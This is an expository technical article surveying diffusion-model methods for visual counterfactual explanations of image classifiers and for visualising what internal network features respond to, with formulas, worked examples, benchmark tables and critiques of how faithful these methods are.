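The cleanest test of the husky classifier would be the same photograph with the snow replaced by grass and nothing else changed. An image generator can make such a picture. A realistic, slightly altered version of an image that the classifier assigns to another class is called a visual counterfactual. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three requirements for one: the classifier should predict the new class with high probability (validity), the picture should look natural (realism), and it should differ from the original as little as possible (closeness).

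Editing an image by following only the classifier's pixel gradient usually produces unrealistic results, so most recent methods use the gradient to steer a diffusion model. The drawback is that the edit then depends on the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

### Adding and removing noise

A diffusion model learns from photographs that a program has deliberately spoiled. At step t, the program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε from a standard normal distribution:

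xₜ = √αₜ × x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) × ε

The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. If αₜ = 0.64, a pixel of 0.8 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes √0.64 × 0.8 + √0.36 × 0.5 = 0.94.

A neural network predicts the noise from the noisy image and the step number. Training requires no class labels and reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. Many photographs could have produced the same noisy image, so the network can predict well only by learning what photographs usually look like.

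To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, it uses the predicted noise to compute the mean μ of the slightly cleaner image, then adds a little fresh noise with variance Σ. The model's generative prior is its tendency to produce some kinds of image more often than others.

The program edits an existing photograph by adding only part of the noise and denoising from there. The broad layout stays while the model redraws the details. Augustin and colleagues start halfway through a schedule of 200 steps. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

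### Where the classifier's gradient enters

Denoising alone returns a plausible photograph but has no reason to change its class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added classifier guidance, which follows from Bayes' rule. For an image x and a class y,

p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x removes p(y), which does not depend on x:

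∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term, since its predicted noise divided by −√(1 − αₜ) estimates ∇ log p(xₜ). The classifier supplies the second. In practice, the classifier's gradient shifts the mean of each denoising step:

guided mean = μ + s × Σ × ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

where s is the strength of the guidance. For a pixel with a mean of 0.50, a variance of 0.01 and a derivative of 4, the guided mean is 0.54 at s = 1 and 0.70 at s = 5. The shift is only an approximation to Bayes' rule. As Augustin and colleagues point out, it assumes that the guiding function has low curvature, which is hard to verify.

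A small example shows how the prior affects the result. Suppose a generator trained mostly on winter photographs draws dogs on snow 90% of the time and dogs on grass 10% of the time. The classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.2 on snow and 0.8 on grass. Sampling in proportion to the prior times the classifier's probability to the power s gives:

| Strength | Weight of snow | Weight of grass | Share with snow | Share with grass |
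|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| s = 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 69% | 31% |
| s = 3 | 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072 | 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512 | 12% | 88% |

At s = 1, most of the generated "huskies" stand on snow, although snow makes this classifier less likely to predict "husky". Someone who saw a few of these pictures could wrongly conclude that snow makes the prediction more likely. At s = 3, the classifier's influence dominates.

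Raising s further risks producing adversarial patterns, because the classifier also assigns them a high probability. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that guided sampling can be seen as a gradient-based attack on the classifier. In *DocVCE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) report that direct guidance tended to produce adversarial examples in early experiments with scanned documents.

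### Giving the classifier a clean image

Guidance needs the classifier's gradient at every step, but the image is noisy until the end and most classifiers are trained only on clean images. Dhariwal and Nichol's method uses a classifier trained on noisy images, which doesn't help when the aim is to explain an existing classifier.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, compared applying classifiers to an estimate of the clean image with applying them directly to the noisy images. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, assigned 95% of the edited images to the intended class with the first method and 37% with the second. Two classifiers whose training had included noisy images showed no such drop.

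*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) presents DiME, which obtains the clean image at every step by running the whole remaining denoising process without guidance. It then applies the classifier to the result. With 60 guided steps, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps per photograph. Backpropagating through all of them would need too much memory, so DiME inverts the noising formula instead. If the noise is held fixed, x₀ changes by 1/√αₜ for each unit of change in xₜ, so DiME multiplies the clean image's gradient by that factor. The loss includes a classification term and a perceptual term. The perceptual term penalises differences from the original photograph in the activations of another network. If the class does not change, DiME raises the weight of the classification term and tries again.

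FastDiME, by Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replaces the inner denoising with a single calculation known as Tweedie's formula:

clean estimate = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) × predicted noise) / √αₜ

For the noisy pixel of 0.94, a predicted noise of 0.4 gives (0.94 − 0.24)/0.8 = 0.875, close to the true 0.8. Computation now grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square, and Weng and colleagues report a speed-up of about 20 times. They also argue that the estimate gives steadier gradients because it averages all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. But an average can be unlike any real image. If a noisy face could equally have a closed mouth or a broad smile, the estimate is a blur of the two, and the classifier may respond to it unhelpfully.

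Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, turn the procedure round. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the photograph, but places a diffusion model in front of the classifier as a filter. The filter adds a little noise, five steps out of 50 for faces, and removes it again. This wipes out faint patterns, so the attack can succeed only through changes large enough to survive. It minimises

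classification loss of filter(x′) for the new class + λ × distance between x′ and x

ACE then marks the areas that changed most, restores the original image everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the edited and original areas. Weng and colleagues object that the blending doesn't use the classifier, so the predicted class could change back.

### Borrowing a gradient from a robust classifier

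Augustin and colleagues found that using a clean estimate was not enough. When they guided the diffusion model with Swin, an ordinary transformer classifier, the predicted class changed but the pictures looked almost the same. They therefore added a second classifier, adversarially trained to be robust, whose gradients look more like objects.

Let v be the gradient of the classifier being explained and w the gradient of the robust helper classifier. If w lies within 30° of v, the method uses w. Otherwise it projects w onto a cone of 30° around v. For example, in two dimensions, suppose v points along (1, 0) and w points along (0.17, 0.98), 80° away. The projection then points along (0.87, 0.50). A small step in this direction still raises the probability that the explained classifier gives to the new class, but the component perpendicular to v comes entirely from the helper.

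This happens nearly all the time. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients at 100 steps for each of 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. It concludes that the changes cannot be attributed solely to the classifier under study. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) goes further and describes the edit as based primarily on the robust model when the gradients differ greatly. Although v still makes up most of the projected direction by length, it may look like noise while the helper's part contains recognisable shapes, so the helper can supply most of what a person sees.

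### How researchers score a counterfactual

The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the new class. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a standard network's activations for two sets of images. Lower scores are better. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that FID gives counterfactuals misleadingly low scores, because most of their pixels are copied from the originals they are compared with. Their corrected version, sFID, compares the edited images from one half of a dataset with the unedited images from the other half. A method that changed nothing would still score very well on sFID, so sFID is of little use without the flip rate.

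A face-recognition network measures how similar the edited face is to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. A general-purpose network does this for other images. Another common measure is the number of attributes, other than the intended one, that have changed according to a separate classifier.

In their work on DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues criticised that count because attributes in real data are correlated, and a classifier may have learned to use the wrong one. If a smile detector relies on lipstick, a faithful counterfactual should alter the lipstick, which would worsen its score. They proposed a measure that accounts for these correlations. More generally, all these metrics measure the quality of an edit without comparing it with the reasons for the classifier's decision.

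### MaskDiME

Later methods limit the edit to part of the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) fixes the region in advance. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, choose it afresh at every step. Their method, released in February 2026, starts from step 60 of 200, as DiME does, and needs no training of its own. Each step has four parts:

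1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at the current clean image and average its absolute values over the three colours.
2. Mark the pixels with the largest values, 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for most other tasks. Within this wide mask, mark a narrower one with the top half or quarter of the pixels. Enlarge both slightly.
3. Take a guided denoising step inside the wide mask. Outside it, insert the original photograph with the right amount of noise.
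4. Estimate the clean image with Tweedie's formula. Keep the estimate inside the narrow mask and the original photograph elsewhere, and use the result in the next step.

For a 128 × 128 pixel image of a face, the wide mask starts with about 820 pixels and the narrow one with about 410. Guo and colleagues added the narrow mask because the classifier's gradient shrinks as the image approaches the new class, and the losses that move the image back towards the original then have more influence than the classifier.

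They tested the parts of the method by adding a smile to faces, or removing one, in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs:

| Version | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| The same with guidance eight times as strong | 100% | 15.94 |
| With a fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| With one changing mask | 100% | 0.71 |
| With both masks | 100% | 0.71 |

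Replacing DiME's inner denoising with the one-step estimate badly degraded the results, and the masks restored their quality. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a mask fills most of the picture with original pixels and so lowers FID. On the corrected sFID, the masked method scores 3.29 and DiME 4.89, an advantage of a factor of 1.5 rather than the 4.5 measured with FID.

### FiRe

In *FiRe* (August 2026), Zeng, Guo and colleagues make all changes at one noise level instead of moving step by step from noisy to clean. They argue that early steps are too noisy to keep an edit in one place and late steps leave too little freedom to make it. FiRe mixes the photograph with noise once, in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4. A separately trained network, Pixel Mean Flow, turns the noisy image into a clean one in a single pass, and does so better than Tweedie's formula.

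FiRe makes up to 15 updates:

1. Compute the gradient of the new class's score at the current clean image, using SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies. Keep the largest connected area among the highest-ranked pixels and enlarge it slightly.
2. Add this area to a hard mask that accumulates all the areas found so far. Give the current area soft edges to make a second mask.
3. Change the noisy image inside the hard mask, following the gradient of a loss that combines the new class with similarity to the original. Reset everything outside the mask.
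4. Predict the clean image and blend it with the original photograph through the soft mask.
5. Stop if the new class has a probability of at least 0.85.

The hard mask has to keep every area it has already included, because the edit builds up over several updates at one noise level. If an area dropped out of the mask, the reset would erase a half-finished change.

The size of each update also varies. After the first, it is

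0.02 × (update number / 14) × (0.85 − p) / 0.85

where p is the current probability of the new class and the count starts from 0. At update 7 with p = 0.34, the size is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006. The updates therefore grow if the image resists and shrink as it nears the threshold.

Early stopping lowered sFID from 22.9 to 17.9 for smiles on CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of the face dataset, without changing the flip rate of 99.9%. More than 99% of the successful edits finished within ten updates. At a noise level of 0.2 the flip rate fell to 87.3%, and at 0.8 sFID rose to 35.1. But the stopping threshold of 0.85 is arbitrary. With two classes, the prediction flips at 0.5, so the final image contains more change than was needed to change the prediction.

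### When the generator and the classifier disagree

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, released in October 2026, deal directly with the conflict between the two models. CLEAR works on a compressed version of the image, which saves time. Its generator predicts a velocity v, the direction in which the noisy compressed image should move to become a natural one. The classifier supplies a push u towards the new class. If the two point in opposing directions, CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the part along v. The fraction it removes is

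β = −cos(angle between u and v) / 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1

For v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32 and β is 0.63. The opposing part shrinks from −1 to −0.37, so the push becomes (−0.37, 3).

Conflict was frequent in all the tasks, and became more frequent but weaker towards the end of generation. CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part on average. When Zeng and colleagues kept all of it on the smile task, FID rose from 2.18 to 4.47. When they removed all of it, the flip rate fell from 99.6% to 95.6%. CLEAR also takes its mask from Grad-CAM and pastes the original pixels back outside the mask, because compression alone alters the background slightly.

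These choices make better pictures, but they also affect the explanation. If a classifier relies on features that ordinary photographs lack, its gradient will oppose the diffusion model, and CLEAR weakens the gradient in those cases.

Concept-based counterfactuals give the generator an even larger role. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, published in July 2026, build a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into the denoising network. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model predicts the noise twice, once with the changed concepts and once with the concepts it infers from the image. It then exaggerates the difference:

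guided noise = (1 + w) × noise with changed concepts − w × noise with inferred concepts

A gradient still determines the mask, but the content of the edit comes from what the generator has learned about the concept.

Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to images of women, a rare combination in CelebA. A version of Augustin and colleagues' method that works on compressed images changed the prediction in 74.8% of cases, often with visible flaws. The concept-based method changed it in 1.3% of cases and otherwise left the face mostly unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues present this as respecting the correlations in the data, and state that those correlations drive the edits. However, the beards are missing because of the generator, so their absence doesn't show whether a beard detector works on women. The detector might respond strongly to a beard that the generator does not produce.

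### Results on faces, roads and X-rays

The next table gives results for smiles on CelebA-HQ. The last column gives the average number of attributes that changed besides the smile.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Face similarity | Other attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| ACE | 95.0% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
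| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

The three methods from 2026 perform similarly but differ more in speed. Guo and colleagues found MaskDiME to be more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, but its clean-image network first needed 8.5 to 20.4 hours of training on four processors for each dataset. CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME, and used generators that others had already trained.

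For road scenes from a driving dataset, the classifier predicts either "forward" or "slow down". MaskDiME changed the prediction for every image, ACE for 99.9% and DiME for 90.5%. ACE's edited images were somewhat more realistic than MaskDiME's (an sFID of 6.25 against 7.85). Some of MaskDiME's edits changed the colour of a traffic light, which is a sensible feature for such a classifier to use.

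Zeng and colleagues removed pacemakers from chest X-rays. FiRe changed the prediction every time, with an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME, 29.2 for FastDiME and 51.7 for DiME. The changed prediction shows that the classifier no longer detects a pacemaker. Testing whether a separate classifier for heart disease relies on pacemakers requires running that classifier on the edited X-rays.

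On ImageNet, which is harder, DiME never changed the predicted class when the task was to turn a chestnut horse into a zebra or the reverse, while MaskDiME did so in 99.7% of cases and CLEAR in 99.9%. Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients can still misplace MaskDiME's mask on such data.

### Separating the classifier from the rest

At least four things influence the finished edit: the classifier being explained, the generator's prior, the losses that keep the image close to the original, and the mask. A helper classifier, if used, is a fifth. One way to measure the influence of the classifier being explained is to repeat the edit without it.

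Väth and colleagues did this by replacing the classifier with a network with random weights. Its gradients contain no information about any class, so the edits should not have moved towards the target. They made the edits with the method of Augustin and colleagues, including its robust helper classifier, and then ran other classifiers on the results. The table shows how often each of these other classifiers predicted the target class, for sensible pairs such as cheetah to leopard.

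| Judge | Random network, with helper | ConvNeXt, with helper | ConvNeXt, without helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robust helper itself | 21% | 28% | 1% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 36% | 6% |
| UNet | 22% | 40% | 5% |
| Swin | 14% | 54% | 20% |

The helper alone turns a cheetah into a leopard about a fifth of the time. ConvNeXt adds only a little to this according to the first two judges. Without the helper, the recognisable change nearly disappears, even though ConvNeXt still assigned 83% of the images to the target class. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any edit that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This removes every edit made for the random network, but the remaining edits still include the helper's contribution.

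They also take low agreement between judges as a sign that most classifiers rely on features that don't matter for the class. This is possible, but low agreement could equally come from a sound classifier that is vulnerable to adversarial changes. An accurate counterfactual can also fail the test. For example, if only the husky classifier relies on snow, replacing the snow with grass should change its decision but no other classifier's.

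Another control is to explain two classifiers with the same generator. Augustin and colleagues explained three ImageNet classifiers with one diffusion model trained without class labels, so the class information came from the classifiers and the helper. If edits made with the same random noise differ between two classifiers, the difference must come from the classifiers. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it may come from a feature the classifiers share or from the shared generator. For example, the edits for all three classifiers changed roofs and towers to turn a building into a church or a stupa.

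Comparing single pictures can also hide a real difference between classifiers. In the example with snow and grass, suppose a second classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.8 on snow and 0.2 on grass, the reverse of the first. At s = 1, snow appears in 97% of the second classifier's pictures and 69% of the first's. If we took one picture from each, both would probably show snow, although the classifiers favour opposite backgrounds. At s = 3, the shares are 99.8% and 12%. Comparing many edits at several strengths is therefore worthwhile.

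As a further check, Saifullah and colleagues undo parts of an edit, restoring the original document patch by patch wherever the new label does not need the change. Suppose the two-input "wolf" network, y = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), predicts "wolf" when its score is above 1. The husky on snow, with ground brightness 0.9 and coat brightness 0.4, scores 2.7. A generator has learned that dogs on grass tend to have paler coats, so its edit changes the ground to 0.4 and the coat to 0.6, and the score drops to 0. Restoring the coat leaves the score at 0, but restoring the ground raises it to 2.1. The change to the ground alone therefore accounts for the new class, and the paler coat was the generator's addition.

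The strongest control uses classifiers that have been deliberately biased. Weng and colleagues propose training three classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples contain a possible shortcut, such as a pacemaker in X-rays of diseased patients. They then remove or add the shortcut in a balanced set of test images and record how much each classifier's confidence changes. A separate classifier that only recognises the shortcut guides the edits, so the classifiers being tested do not influence the images. If confidence changes more in the classifiers trained on more biased data, the changes reflect reliance on the shortcut. If it also changes a lot in the classifier trained on balanced data, the generator has probably altered something besides the shortcut.

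### Do counterfactuals reveal causes?

Guo and colleagues write that visual counterfactuals "uncover the causal factors behind model decisions", unlike methods that show correlations. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that counterfactuals are difficult to validate from a causal perspective without known correct answers.

A classifier is a fixed function of its input, so if the edited image gets a different class, the edit as a whole caused the difference. But some visible parts of the edit may not have contributed. In the example above, the coat changed but had no effect on the class.

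An edit also doesn't show that other changes would have failed. If snow on the ground and snow on the trees are each enough for "wolf", a counterfactual for a snowless photograph may add only one of them. Running a method several times with different noise can produce alternatives, but the mask limits how different they are. On a standard measure of variety, DiME scored 0.214, MaskDiME 0.040 and ACE 0.017. Guo and colleagues attribute DiME's high score to irrelevant changes in the background. That is plausible for smiles, but the husky classifier bases its decision on the background.

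A mask built from gradients can also exclude a cause of the prediction. If the "wolf" score is saturated with respect to snow, the mask will tend to fall elsewhere. Guo and colleagues treat the match between their edits and a SmoothGrad map as a sign that the edits fall in the right place. But the mask comes from the same classifier's gradients, so the edits and the map would largely agree even if both left out the snow.

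Finally, a cause of the classifier's output need not be a cause of the real-world property it predicts. Weng and colleagues use smiling as a shortcut for predicting age. Removing a smile may make a classifier call a face older, although the person's age has not changed. The classifier is then responding to something in the edit, perhaps the smile, the lines around the mouth that changed with it, or both.

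## Using diffusion models to show what internal units respond to

Researchers can steer a diffusion model using the activation of one neuron or learned feature, or the disagreement between two classifiers, instead of steering it towards another class. Generation then does not have to start from a photograph. The aim is the same as in activation maximisation, but the diffusion model keeps the image realistic. However, the model's prior can also add things that the unit does not respond to.

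### DiG-IN: optimising the generator's inputs

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of an image (a latent) and then decodes it into pixels. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with a text prompt and once with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

DiG-IN keeps the weights of the generator and the classifier fixed and optimises three inputs to the generator: the initial noisy latent, the numerical encoding of the prompt, and the encoding of the empty prompt. Both encodings have a separate copy for every denoising step, so the prompt can effectively change between steps. The sampler adds no fresh noise, so these inputs fully determine the image. The backward pass can therefore run from the activation to the pixels, then through the decoder and all 25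 denoising steps to the inputs.

The program recomputes most intermediate values during the backward pass because storing them all would take too much memory. This technique, called gradient checkpointing, still gives the exact gradient. Ordinary guidance, by contrast, never revises earlier denoising steps. To discourage adversarial patterns, Augustin and colleagues average the loss over 16 random crops with a little added noise.

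### Images on which two classifiers disagree

To compare classifiers f and g, DiG-IN maximises the difference between the probabilities they give to a class y:

p_f(y | image) − p_g(y | image)

The search starts from a prompt such as "a photograph of a koala". In one comparison, f was an adversarially trained vision transformer and g was an ordinary one. They initially classified the image as a koala with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.96, respectively. After optimisation, the koala had the same shape but a smooth, cartoon-like surface, and the probabilities were 0.86 and 0.00. This agrees with earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape.

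Comparing an ImageNet classifier with CLIP was more useful for finding faults. CLIP can classify images without training on the classes, by measuring how well an image matches each class name. DiG-IN looked for images that CLIP assigned to a class and the ImageNet classifier did not. CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and spoons on wooden tables as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the images showed the words or a bar against a background of outer space. CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name without combining them correctly.

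CLIP might have misclassified these images only because the generator had added some unnoticed pattern. To check, Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, for real pictures that fitted the same descriptions. CLIP made the same errors on many real pictures of stone bridges and spoons. The evidence was weaker for waffles, because the ordinary classifier also labelled some of them waffle irons. The search returned only a few suitable pictures for "space bar". On ImageNet's validation photographs, CLIP labelled 14% of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

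A search of this kind can also miss faults. For example, DiG-IN will not find an error that occurs only in images Stable Diffusion cannot generate.

### Neurons for different kinds of water

DiG-IN visualises a neuron in the last hidden layer by maximising its activation. It first has a vision-language model list the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, then uses the most effective object name as the starting prompt.

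Four neurons in one ImageNet classifier responded to different kinds of water. Images optimised for each neuron gave it a mean activation between 12.7 and 18.2, while images optimised for the other three never gave it a mean above 2.7. The word "water" described the neurons poorly. For one neuron, two images generated from that word produced activations of 0.02 and 2.12, compared with 7.95 and 7.24 for two of the most activating training photographs and 17.61 and 16.42 for two optimised images. The optimised images separate the neurons clearly, but they produce activations about twice as high as those photographs did, so they may exaggerate a property that ordinary water has only to a small degree.

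DiG-IN can also start from a photograph and change the background while penalising changes to the object. Other researchers had labelled one neuron as a spurious cue for "fiddler crab". Lowering that neuron's activation from 2.24 to 0.02 removed the sand around a crab and reduced the class probability from 0.93 to 0.04. A similar edit added a fireboat's water-jet feature to a photograph of a grey whale and raised the probability of "fireboat" from 0.00 to 0.97. These edits are better evidence than a picture made from noise because they connect the feature to a decision and leave the main object largely in place.

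### Steering through words

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimises only the prompt. It replaces one or more words with adjustable vectors, which need not correspond to any real word. Each optimisation step uses new starting noise, so the vectors have to work for many images, not just one. The generator is a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, which keeps the backward pass short.

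For one older ImageNet classifier, the optimised images for "bee" showed flowers without bees, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees without a sled. An earlier method, which searched the inputs of another kind of generator, had produced images of bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that its generator concealed the bias because it could produce only images like its training data. The same argument applies to Stable Diffusion, whose training data are broader but still limited. The flower images show that flowers can be enough for "bee", but a bee without flowers might also be enough.

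Placing a fixed phrase before the adjustable vectors can direct the search. The phrase "a texture of" directs it towards textures that raise the class score, and "a shape of" directs it towards shapes that do so. But the results depend on the random starting point, and some searches end in unclear images.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires real words. A language model called BERT fills the gaps in a sentence, and the gradient adjusts a set of vectors placed in front of that sentence. Choosing a word is a discrete step that normally has no useful gradient, so DEXTER uses a differentiable approximation called Gumbel-softmax. The gradient reaching the vectors was still too small, so a second loss with a shorter gradient path also adjusts them. This loss leaves BERT itself unchanged but makes it more likely to repeat the words that have given the best average result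 so far.

The prompts were tested on 30 classes, with 100 images for each. Half of the classes had features labelled spurious, and the other half had features that belong to the object. Each score is the percentage of images that activated the intended class.

| Prompt | Spurious features | Object features | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| ChatGPT description | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
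| DiffExplainer caption | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER without the second loss | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

DEXTER's advantage over prompting with the class name alone comes almost entirely from classes with spurious features. These classes most need an explanation, because the class name does not mention the spurious cue. DEXTER then captions 50 images and has a language model write a report on the classifier's biases. The captions can leave out a texture or lighting effect that affected the classifier. As a check, Carnemolla and colleagues added the main cue from each report to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. These cues therefore had some influence, but the check cannot detect anything the reports missed.

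### The distribution closest to natural images

A single picture of a feature leaves out the other images that activate it. In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed that an explanation should be a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. They look for a distribution q whose mean activation reaches a chosen level m and which otherwise stays as close as possible to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

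KL(q‖p) = average over images from q of log(q(x) / p(x))

The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is just large enough for the mean activation to reach m. At β = 0, q is the distribution of natural images. As β rises, images that activate the feature become more common.

To see why this is the best choice, take any other distribution r with the same mean activation. For the solution q, log(q/p) equals βs − log Z, so its average depends only on the mean activation and is the same under r as under q. Splitting log(r/p) into log(r/q) + log(q/p) and averaging over r gives

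KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + KL(q‖p)

The term KL(r‖q) is positive unless r and q are identical, so any other distribution is further from natural images than q, including any other distribution that a text prompt can produce. Zhou and colleagues call this loss a prompt information bottleneck.

### Why top examples give a different picture

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the photographs that activate it most, or at all those that activate it above a threshold. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 on the 90% of photographs that show neither frost nor snow, 1 on the 9% that show frost, and 2 on the 1% that show deep snow. The table compares two thresholds with the solution above.

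| Selection | Neither | Frost | Deep snow | KL from natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0.9 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.30 |
| Activation above 1.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.61 |
| Soft weighting, mean 1.1 | 29% | 32% | 39% | 1.51 |
| Soft weighting, mean 1.2 | 24% | 31% | 44% | 1.75 |

Someone would probably call this a frost feature at the lower threshold and a snow feature at the slightly higher one. The lower threshold also selects mostly images that barely pass it. The top four of 1,000 photographs would all show deep snow. Soft weighting changes gradually and shows both frost and snow. Its first row has the same mean activation as the lower threshold but is closer to natural images, as follows from the proof.

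However, 29% of the images in that row do not activate the feature at all, because the requirement applies only to the average. A viewer who sees a few of these images without their activations could be misled.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on points in a plane, in four clusters around (±2, ±2). The score depended on a point's direction from the centre and ranged from 0 towards the upper right to 8 in the opposite direction. Distance here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The last two columns show how far each distribution moved when the required mean rose by 0.08.

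| Mean score | Distance from p, threshold | Distance from p, soft | Movement, threshold | Movement, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

### EnergyDPS on a real network

Zhou and colleagues draw images from q using EnergyDPS, which works like classifier guidance on an estimate of the clean image, with βs in place of the log class probability. EnergyDPS only approximates q, because exact sampling would need a different correction at every noise level, which is generally impossible to compute.

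They applied it to DINOv3, a vision model trained without class labels, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned each method so that its images activated a feature roughly as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most. The table gives averages for 100 random features. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The table gives the lowest and highest of their average ratings.

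| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human ratings | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.02–2.77 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.31–2.24 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.31–3.57 | 96 |

All four raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average rating. The ratings are good evidence that its images are legible, but a clear shared concept could still come partly from the generator. The quality measures are even less informative about faithfulness. With a generator trained only on faces, which is plainly poorly suited to drawing arbitrary features, EnergyDPS still scored 0.48 and 6.74, above MACO on both measures.

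The prompt methods failed in different ways. On a feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer's adjustable vectors reached 16.5 on the same feature. For many features, though, its images showed something different from both the top photographs and the other methods' images. Using a prompt can therefore make the content of an image less representative of the feature even when the activation is high.

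One feature showed why it is useful to generate images at a range of activations. At low activations, the images contained green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. At high activations, they nearly always contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. The top examples alone would have suggested that the feature simply detects balls. The main DINOv3 comparison nevertheless used very high activations, and EnergyDPS switched off its guidance whenever the activation passed a cap. Neither choice follows from the formula for q, so the comparison tests a practical image generator more than the distributional theory behind it.

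A related method from neuroscience is also meant to show more than the images that produce the strongest response. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) steers a diffusion model to show how an image's meaning changes with groups of variables inferred from brain recordings.

### Drawing what a component sends onwards

The methods so far look for images that excite a unit. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, instead draw what one component contributes to the network's output. They study the image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, a vision transformer that already has a diffusion model for turning its outputs into pictures. Their Diffusion Steering Lens works on one attention head, or on one of the blocks that process each token separately:

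1. Run the photograph and an image of random noise through the encoder, and record the component's outputs x and x*.
2. Replace the component's output with x* + 100 × (x − x*), which greatly exaggerates what is specific to the photograph.
3. Replace the outputs of all later heads and blocks with those from the noise image, so that they cannot respond to the change.
4. Pass the final result to the diffusion model and draw it.

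If one entry of the output is 0.5 for the photograph and 0.2 for noise, its new value is 30.2. An earlier method, Diffusion Lens, decodes internal activations without this exaggeration. It produced recognisable images of the encoder's combined activations from about layer 30 of 48, but mostly failed for single heads.

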